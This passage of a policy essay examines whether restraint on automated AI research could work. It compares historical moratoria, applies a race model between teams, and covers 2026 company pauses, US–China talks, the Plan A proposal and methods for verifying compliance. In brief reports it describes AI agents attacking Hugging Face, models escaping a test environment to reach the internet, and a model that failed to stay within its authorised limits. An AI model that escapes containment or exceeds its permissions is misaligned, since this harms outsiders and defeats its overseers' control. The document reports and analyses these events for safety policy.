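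A second attempt went better. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and Columbia kept secret the discovery that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to bombs. After that, in June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Breit offered to have withheld papers published later with their original dates. France was falling to Germany, and physicists who would have opposed him six months earlier now agreed.

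This censorship hid results from rivals but did not stop the experiments, which the United States soon made part of its secret bomb programme. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The lack of publications also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, and he warned Stalin.

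### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put the combined, or recombinant, DNA back into the bacterium, but Berg stopped after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. When a new technique made such combinations much easier, a committee led by Berg asked the world's scientists in July 1974 to halt some kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

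The halt lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume under rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and deferred the riskiest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, made the rules a condition of funding. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities, even though they didn't have to. The feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules.

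Several historians dispute the flattering version of Asilomar, which has become the standard example of responsible science. Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace uses, complained that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves. The organisers deliberately left out military uses, though the Soviet Union was already turning to genetic engineering for secret weapons. Many participants hoped above all to keep outsiders from regulating them. Henry Bourne, whom Grace also cites, reports that two inventors of the technique claimed the atmosphere made people afraid to vote as they really thought. Susan Wright, in her 1994 book *Molecular Politics*, attributed the later loosening of the rules partly to commercial competition, and not only to evidence of safety.

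James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted it for the opposite reason. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

Everyone did comply, but these criticisms make the achievement smaller. Berg's committee kept its list of experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it, and everyone expected a decision within months. Grace finds it unclear whether the same scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the danger had looked serious. Pollack, whose objection started the affair, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if the work had been his own.

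### Virus experiments, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus a new or stronger ability, often to learn how a natural strain might become dangerous. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

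In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the US government stopped paying for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air in mammals. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause interrupted 21 projects, but the NIH later let 10 continue.

Compliance depended heavily on how the restricted research was defined. In 2016 the NIH decided that grant-funded work on hybrid bat coronaviruses, some of it done in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, but required the researchers to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Critics later argued that the pause should have covered this work from the start.

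The NIH ended the three-year pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals, but the argument continued. In 2025 the NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, as Reason (2025) reported. In July 2026 the government barred federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research, under the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that stopping all such work by American organisations, including privately funded work, would take a new law.

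### Edited embryos, 2015–2018

A change to the DNA of an early embryo can pass to all later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They set no end date and didn't object to laboratory research. Many countries already had laws against such pregnancies, and Chinese guidelines forbade them.

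The norm held for almost three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. A third child was born the next year. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none warned the public. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

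The norm survived the breach. When the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. But punishment and condemnation could come only after the births. Responding afterward may be enough to protect a norm when one violation harms a few people, but it would be little use against an experiment that sets off an intelligence explosion.

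### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Several of them had previously wanted to make one. The group thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to do so.

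Attempts to create mirror life have so far been restricted only by warnings, refusals to fund them and a partial funding ban. Several American funders have said they will not support such attempts, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times, reports that by the end of a meeting in Singapore in late September 2026, UNESCO's bioethics committee had called for a worldwide moratorium and a new American funding ban explicitly covered mirror organisms, but there was still no binding global prohibition.

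Nobody is known to have broken the norm, but it has hardly been tested, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Scientists also disagree about which research the norm should cover. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some methods for making them would also help someone build a whole mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends a code of conduct and voluntary commitments before any regulation of these methods.

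In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that some scientists might make mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the organism. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable signs before the first success, and by then it might be too late to contain the organism. Their advice is almost the opposite of Szilard's. They consider secrecy unworkable because the materials and skills are available worldwide. They want the United States to share its risk assessments with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying.

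### Nuclear tests

Bans on nuclear tests forbid experiments to limit the weapons countries can build. A country can build a simple atomic bomb without a full test, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. But it could hardly trust a hydrogen bomb, or a warhead small enough for a missile, without testing it. Test bans therefore do more to slow the improvement of weapons than to prevent a country from building its first one.

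In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small ones from earthquakes. A complete ban followed in 1996, but it has never come into force because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. Most governments have still behaved as if it were in force, and in the quarter-century after 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced tests.

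Nuclear tests are hard to hide, which helps to explain this. An underground nuclear explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different patterns of seismic waves. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake. Radioactive gas may also leak out and drift for thousands of kilometres. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton, but seismic stations detected it immediately, and a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon about two weeks later. A government can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but it still risks being caught.

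An AI experiment may use just as much energy without producing any such signal. A thousand H100 chips and their cooling draw roughly 1.4 megawatts. They would take 29 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, using about 3.5 trillion joules, more than four-fifths of the energy of a one-kiloton explosion. The chips would release that energy as heat over the whole month, while a bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. Satellites and electricity bills can reveal a large data centre, but its chips give off much the same heat whether they are running an experiment or answering customers' questions.

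Nuclear tests and training runs also differ in what they leave behind. A nuclear test destroys the device, and the government must still turn what it learned into weapons, so detecting the test the next day leaves time to organise sanctions before the country has a new arsenal. A training run leaves a finished model that is ready to copy, so learning of it the day after it ends may be too late.

### How AI research compares

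| Case | People able to do the work | Visibility to outsiders | Commercial value | Agreement about the danger | Safe way to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few laboratories | Low before publication | Hopes of nuclear power | Weak | None |
| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing field | Low, though colleagues talked | Little at first | Fairly strong | Graded containment |
| Virus experiments | Specialised laboratories | Funders saw the proposals | Little | Weak | Review of each project |
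| Edited embryos | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Potentially large | Strong, at least for the time being | None agreed |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Low | Little, except for mirror molecules | Strong among the scientists involved | None, but few want one |
| Nuclear tests | A few governments | High, except for very small tests | Almost none | Strong about fallout | Little need, thanks to simulation |
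| AI research | A few companies for the largest runs, thousands of people for small experiments | Data centres are visible, but their work is not | Very large | Divided | None agreed |

AI research most resembles the successful cases in that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs. If each group independently had a 95% chance of obeying a restriction, ten groups would all obey it 60% of the time, but a hundred would all obey it only 0.6% of the time. Restraint can still fail when very few groups are involved. In early 1939 just two groups, in New York and Paris, were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and one group's refusal was enough to defeat the attempt at restraint. Weart notes that the French and Fermi both believed scientists everywhere were working on it, and AI companies could overestimate their rivals in the same way. Small AI experiments are more like embryo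 editing, where many people had the skills and it took only one team to break the norm.

AI research is about as hard for outsiders to monitor as work in a biology laboratory. Biologists partly solved this problem through funders and journals, which learned of experiments early and could refuse to support them. AI companies pay for their own research and don't have to publish it, so funders and journals have little influence over them. Recombinant DNA companies did voluntarily follow rules, but Grace found that they had strong incentives to do so, and the rules let them continue working.

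AI's commercial value makes it look much more like the cases where restraint failed. Joliot-Curie worried about losing money for nuclear power more than a decade before anyone could sell it, while AI companies already sell what their research produces. In the 1970s Congress considered controlling recombinant DNA research, and Berg told Grace that people lost interest in a ban once commercial products were in prospect. Martin Rees, an astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, suspects that commercial pressure, stronger competition and the larger number of scientists would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar harder today. AI companies did pause temporarily in 2026 despite commercial pressure, but a company that stops for a few weeks to fix a fault in its own systems gives up much less than one that stops for years.

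Scientists are more concerned about AI than they were in 2015, when Grace found that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk from it. Hinton and Bengio now want governments to be able to pace automated research. Most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues considered such research a severe risk, though they disagreed about whether growth would be explosive. Szilard and Fermi had a similar disagreement, and it took a war to unite American physicists. The biologists who warned about mirror life had an easier task, because hardly anyone had built a career or a company on making the organism.

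The scientists at Asilomar could also say what would make it safe to continue. They had sealed laboratories and planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outside them, though Grace reports that these bacteria proved hardier than their makers had believed. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and their containment can fail too, as it did when models broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment in July 2026. A halt with no condition for ending it looks permanent to the people who must obey it. Biologists can accept a permanent ban on mirror bacteria because they can get nearly all the benefits from mirror molecules, whereas AI companies would have to give up better versions of the product they sell.

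## Would rival companies and governments hold back?

Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that work towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected safety rules to fail for the same reason, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

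Vinge's argument depends more on the appeal of each step toward superintelligence than on the appeal of superintelligence itself. A government can dread superintelligence and still want next year's better programming assistant, and then the one after that. But the argument holds only if each step is worth having and somebody else is able and willing to take it. Those conditions are not always met. Hardly anyone wanted a mirror bacterium, and when Berg's committee asked biologists to stop some of their experiments in 1974, they all did. Vinge offered no way to tell how strong competition has to be before restraint fails. A small mathematical model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute makes that question easier to analyze.

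### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses only its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

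A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own, and all the teams have chosen the same s. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

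s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk. Greater enmity between teams also lowers s, while a larger µ raises it because skill then matters more than haste.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when all teams know each other's. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, so the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage from dropping all precautions.

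| What the teams know | Disaster risk: 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks that it would otherwise avoid. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would have reason to cut its own and overtake. With µ = 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 when there are two teams, but only 0.33 when there are five. Adding teams therefore usually makes the race closer and the winner less careful.

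There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. For two teams, with the importance of skill (µ) at 0.5 and enmity (e) at 0.2, the risk is 35% if they know each other's capabilities and 72% if they know only their own. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

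The model leaves out much of what a restriction would rely on. Teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other for years and respond. They can't sign an agreement, and no regulator punishes careless teams. Every team is equally hostile to every other. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. The percentages therefore don't estimate the real danger from AI.

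In the model, an agreement that made every team keep s at 0.9 or above would limit the risk to at most 10%, however many teams took part and whatever they knew about each other. For races without such a rule, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and reducing enmity between them, for example by sharing technology. Keeping capabilities secret would also help in most cases, but they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

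### Holding back alone

The same model can show when restraint by one team helps. If e = 1, capabilities are public, and the leader has a capability of 1.0 to the runner-up's 0.7, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%.

Now suppose the leader promises to keep its safety at 0.9 whatever happens. Its score falls to 0.1, so the runner-up can win with any safety level below 0.6. The runner-up has no reason to go much lower, so the risk drops to just over 40%, even though the leader loses the race.

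Adding a third team with a capability of 0.65 reverses the result. Once the leader is out of contention, the runner-up is only 0.05 ahead of its nearest rival, so it can choose a safety level of at most 0.05 without falling behind, and the risk rises to 95%. Restraint by the leader therefore helps if the teams behind it can be careful without losing the race, but makes things worse if they are close in capability.

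A company that is already six months ahead could also use most of that time for safety work without losing first place. The model also leaves out that followers can copy the leaders cheaply, as Denain and Wu pointed out. If followers make much of their progress by copying, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too once they had caught up.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The leader in the race model behaves the same way when everyone's position is public. This makes sense for a single company, but it offers the least protection when the race is closest. Anthropic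 said in June that the world should have the option of slowing down, but the statement did not by itself slow development.

Some work did stop later in the year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI described this pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic reported its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

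| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

The September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber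 Incidents*.

OpenAI paused for eleven days, about 3% of a year. It alone decided when to restart, and it didn't ask any rival to stop. It also had its own reasons to pause, since a company whose models attack outsiders can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The pauses are good evidence that companies will stop to repair a fault they can see, even in a race, but little evidence that a company would give up its position because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

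OpenAI came closer to that when it shelved plans to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a finished product costs a company money, but it doesn't stop the company from using what it learned to build the next model. OpenAI was training frontier models again within days of the Reuters report.

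On 12 September Dario Amodei went further, proposing three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

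Embedded evaluators can tell outsiders how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. Coordination on pace would slow it down, but no company can coordinate alone. When Anthropic's chief executive published the essay, the company's own models were improving about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies gave up some freedom to organise their own oversight, but none of these measures limits how fast they may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

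### Washington and Beijing

Trump has refused to slow AI down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Vinge expected governments to reason much like this.

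The U.S. and Chinese governments have nevertheless begun to talk. In September they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ on the name (the Chinese one keeps the term "AI") but agree on the substance. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

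Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government would first need to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, a small lead is very dangerous when both sides know about it.

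Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent announced that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That report does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control.

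Neither government gave up any AI research, though if Bessent's account is right, each promised not to let AI start a major operation by itself. VOA notes that the written statements released after the talks did not include the promise, so it will last only as long as both leaders choose to keep it.

They also kept competing. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and China objected. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) had predicted that the race between the two countries would intensify as AI approached human-level ability across most tasks.

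### The terms of Plan A

A deal to slow the research would require much more. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes one in a fictional history where the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

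The countries begin with emergency measures and settle the details later. As hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, outlines the steps, they declare how much compute they have, pause new training runs, negotiate lasting rules and then resume development under those rules. The main terms are:

- National regulators supervise AI companies, and the member countries can verify that the others are complying.
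- A cap limits compute, and members can trade their shares of it.
- Companies make their research public, so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough and no government can secretly train a model to be loyal to it.
- Most progress comes from using more compute, and much less of it from better algorithms.
- Each side puts its newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed.
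- Development pauses again in the mid-2030s.

Preferring compute to better algorithms is sensible because inspectors can count chips but not ideas, and because a better algorithm also helps anyone who is cheating. The publication rule partly undermines that preference, since published methods also reach people with unregistered chips.

In the race model, openness about each team's position leads teams to take more risks, but only if they are free to respond by cutting their precautions. A binding safety standard would prevent that, and openness would then mostly show that rivals were keeping their word. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

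The states would give up speed, but they would still get enormous growth. A reader's comment below the announcement quotes the plan's economic model, in which average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. A government that would never accept a complete halt might accept this. But such growth would also give very powerful technology to every member, including any that later decided to leave.

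### What would have to change for states to accept it?

The authors give Plan A a chance of only 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A simple extension of the race model helps to explain why the chance is so low. Suppose a government thinks its country has an 80% chance of winning an unrestricted race, and regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster (e = 1). A deal on equal terms would leave it with only a 50% chance of leading at the end. It gains from the deal only if:

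0.5 × (chance that the deal avoids disaster) > 0.8 × (chance that the race avoids disaster)

If the government thinks the race has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, the deal must offer more than an 80% chance. If it thinks the race's chance is 70%, it would reject even a perfectly safe deal on equal terms. A country that gives itself only a 20% chance of winning would accept equal terms even if the deal made nobody safer. The side that thinks it is ahead is therefore harder to persuade, and if both think they are ahead, both will refuse.

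Governments might hold back if they were convinced that the race is more dangerous than they think. Trump sees AI as almost completely good, which is far from the view that would make the deal worthwhile. In Plan A, Washington changes its mind after several alarming advances convince officials that events are out of control. Even then, analysts warn that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone, as one of the plan's contributors explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The real alarms of 2026 included hundreds of AI agents attacking a company. The governments responded with an incident channel and a voluntary accord, so convincing them to hold back would probably take a worse shock or different leaders.

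Lower enmity would also help. If the leading government saw a rival's success as half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), the deal would need to make avoiding disaster only 1.2 times as likely as the race would, down from 1.6 times. The deal could also favor the leader. Terms that left it with a 65% chance of staying ahead would be easier for Washington to accept, and China would still gain if it rated its own chances at 20%, though it might not if it expected to catch up.

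Governments would also need enough control over their own companies to keep a promise made to another country, and the American accord doesn't provide it. Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November, just after Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a new law would still need either the signature of a president who opposes controls or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

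The reader who commented on the announcement thought Plan A had missed a more drastic possibility, that the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. In the race model, a takeover need not increase the risk. Replacing five companies with e = 0.5 by two governments with e = 1 changes the risk from 45% to 42% when everyone's capability is public, because having fewer teams roughly offsets the greater hostility. Two governments could also negotiate more easily than five companies, though each would then have its armed forces close to the research.

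There may not be much time to reach a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A deal signed after that might come too late to prevent the resulting jump in research labour.

Even the first step of Plan A, declaring all compute, would be hard. The United States is trying to limit the chips China can buy or rent, while China is building up its own chip industry. Each would have to show its main rival the hardware its position depends on, and believe what the rival showed in return.

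## Could inspectors tell whether known laboratories were complying?

If governments have a list of the AI companies and data centres a restriction covers, inspectors know where to look. But how much they can find out depends on what the restriction forbids.

Inspectors would find it harder to detect restricted research than a large training run. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, and inspectors can count the chips, which come from a handful of factories. A research idea may exist only in someone's notes, and the code that tests it looks much like any other code. About half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would complete in under four days.

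If inspectors could account for 98% of the computing at a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s, the missing 2% would equal the work of 200 chips. That would be enough for about 2,500 such experiments a year, or for a single run to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in about five months. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the computing to rule out a run of that size over a year, and for all but about one part in 125,000 to rule out a single small experiment.

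Two facts about AI research help inspectors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that many ideas work in small tests but fail at scale, so researchers who want to push the frontier need larger experiments too. Research programmes also involve many experiments. If inspectors had a 5% chance of noticing each one, a company that ran 100 would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice entirely. But this assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each experiment, and a company that found a reliable blind spot would use it every time.

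### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

1. The company really did the computing that it reported.
2. That computing was allowed.
3. The company's known chips did nothing else on a large scale.
4. The company has no large stock of unknown chips.

A careful cheater will exploit the weakest check. If three of the four checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the remaining one only 20%, the chance of catching that cheater is close to 20%. The first three checks apply to declared sites, and the fourth concerns hidden ones.

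Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Scher's paper covers research itself and lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, but warns that some may be undesirable. The main ones for declared sites are below, roughly in order of readiness.

| Method | What inspectors see | What it can prove | What it could expose | Does it exist? |
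|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and site inspections | The number, type and location of chips | That declared chips are still in place | The location and size of data centres | Could start at once |
| Resident auditors | People, documents and internal systems | Whether the official records match daily work | Almost any trade secret | Early versions at two companies |
| Registration of research plans | Proposed experiments | That the company asked before it began | Ideas that nobody has used yet | In medicine, but not for AI |
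| Code review by AI | Verdicts on the company's code | Whether the reviewed code uses forbidden methods | Little, if only verdicts leave the building | Only for bugs and security flaws |
| Checks on what chips compute | Logs, network traffic or power use | Whether the reported computing took place | Models and data, without special protection | Mostly unfinished |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | Test scores | That something may have improved | Little | Tests exist, but are hard to interpret |

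### Counting the chips

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, because several data centres can work together on one training run, which a count of buildings would miss.

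Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip was from the server. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Governments would not have to visit sites to locate the chips, but each chip must sign its replies with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

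Arms control offers precedents for all this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports suspected violations, mainly to the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare relevant activities, open records to inspectors and let them interview staff. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that country cannot refuse, though no government has yet used this right. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so the location of a data centre need not be too sensitive to share.

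The comparison fails once inspectors have counted the chips and need to check how they were used. A chip can switch from answering customers to running a forbidden experiment in minutes, and back, without any physical change. Inspectors can use the count to estimate the most a company could have computed, but they still have to find out what it did compute.

### Auditors inside the companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The nearest equivalents at AI companies are the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, who would have access like an employee's.

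Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR access in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends secrecy by arguing that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

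OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for narrower work, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

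Critics say that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, the team must tell the company before any substantial conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the teams' individual members. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

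Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary step but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what.

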